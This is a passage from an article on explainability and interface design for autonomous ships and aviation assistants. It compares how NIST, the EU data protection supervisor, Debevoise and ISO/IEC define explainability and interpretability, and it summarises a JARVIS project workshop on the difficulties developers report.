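The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has similarly been drafting a non-mandatory code for autonomous ships, with adoption scheduled for May 2026. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes a provision in the draft on the working environment and human factors, which covers risk assessment, system design and connectivity. The provision mainly sets requirements for the interface and the team. The review treats "explainable AI" and "automation transparency" as synonyms.

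One design it recommends is a display that traces a ship's manoeuvre to the international collision regulations. This would suit an operator ashore, who could check the cited rule against the chart. But a manoeuvre can comply with a rule that did not cause it. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way. To test whether the ship's software applies this rule, an engineer can move the other vessel to the port side in a simulator. If the ship still makes the same turn, the cited rule was probably not the reason.

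### One word, several definitions

Suppliers and buyers may also use the same term to mean different things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines explainability and interpretability in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The EU's data protection supervisor defines them almost the other way round, according to a summary in National Law Review. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a guide from the law firm Debevoise, is closer to NIST. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability in their AI vocabulary standard.

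| | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | How the system works: a representation of its mechanisms | What its output means, given its purpose |
| EU data protection supervisor | Why the system gave a particular result, in terms for end users | How the model works internally |
| Debevoise | How easily someone can understand the process behind an output | How understandable and helpful the output is to its intended user |
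| ISO and IEC | The system's ability to express the important factors behind its results so that people can understand them | |

A contract for an "interpretable" planner would require a readable model under the European supervisor's definition, while a clear statement of what the proposed route means might be enough under NIST's. The ISO and IEC definition requires the system itself to express the factors behind its results, so a planner with twelve readable rules but no way to communicate them would arguably fail it.

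A newer ISO/IEC document (2025) describes approaches to explainability for different stakeholders, including ways to evaluate it. It can help a buyer choose methods.

### What developers find hard

JARVIS, an EU-funded project, is building digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues ran a 25-minute workshop with 20 of its practitioners, who wrote down their difficulties and discussed one another's products. Two human factors experts sorted about a hundred notes into 13 topics.

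| Topic | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 15 |
| Trust | 11 |
| Interaction | 10 |
| Human capabilities | 9 |
| Measurement, legal aspects, AI level and explainability | 8 each |
| Technical capabilities | 6 |
| Error management | 5 |
| Sharing tasks, situation awareness and teams | 4 each |

Workshop participants most often mentioned difficulty with the interface, specifically how to give users helpful information without overwhelming them. They mentioned explainability about half as often. These counts are a rough guide because the workshop was short, all the participants came from one project, and the groups competed for a badge by collecting as many challenges as they could. Still, the counts suggest that developers struggle at least as much with delivering information as with extracting it from a model.

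The practitioners also wanted to know how to test the collaboration between a person and an AI system. The researchers compared the notes with the National Academies' report, which confirms that such methods still need developing. The practitioners were also concerned about which data on operators a system may record and keep, a data protection question that the report barely covers. An interface that adapts to eye movements or heart rate needs such data, so designers need the answer before they build in the sensors.

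The word "transparency" came up once, in a suggestion to focus on making operators trust the system instead. That suggestion ignores the need for calibrated trust.

One participant asked, "Do we want an AI teammate or do we want a smart system?" Most of the group saw their current products as clever tools, several steps away from teaming. The answer affects what a buyer has to test. If operators decide when to consult the planner, the tests mainly have to check whether they understand its reply. If the planner interrupts them with proposals, the tests also have to cover when it interrupts and what happens to the other aircraft while the operator is reading.
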